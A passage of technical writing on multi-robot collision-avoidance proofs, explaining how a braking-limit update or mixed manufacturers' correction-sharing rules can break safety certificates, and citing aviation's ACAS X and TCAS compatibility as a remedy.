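A software update to one robot can invalidate the certificates of neighbours whose software hasn't changed. Suppose an update limits B's braking to 1.5 metres per second squared to protect fragile cargo. The head-on pair now needs 2.8 metres, but A still relies on 2.5. If both brake fully from that distance, they collide at 1.4 metres per second. If the update had kept B's old braking limit and its rule for sharing corrections, A's proof would still hold, and the engineers would need to recheck only B. Being able to recheck only the updated robot is the main practical advantage of assume-guarantee reasoning over testing the whole fleet again.

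With the mission-level bounds of Cherenson and Panagou, updating the drones' controller can require new missions for the ground vehicles as well. The recorded errors come from the whole team, and κ compares different margins under the same software, so it doesn't account for a new controller.

A robot from another maker may follow a good rule that doesn't fit the team's. Suppose robot A, already on the team, can brake four times as hard as newcomer B. A's maker splits every correction equally, so A makes 50% of it. B's maker splits it according to braking ability, so B makes 20%. Together they make only 70% of the correction they need. Both makers can still have valid safety proofs, as can carmakers that assume different braking limits.

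Aviation avoided this problem by making compatibility a design requirement. ACAS X had to use TCAS's existing messages and advisories, even though this ruled out sideways manoeuvres and sharing more information. Where no such standard exists, a fleet can take full responsibility for avoiding a newcomer until the newcomer's maker has shown which rule it follows. In the head-on example, that means keeping 4.5 metres away instead of 2.5, which works only if the newcomer does not speed up.
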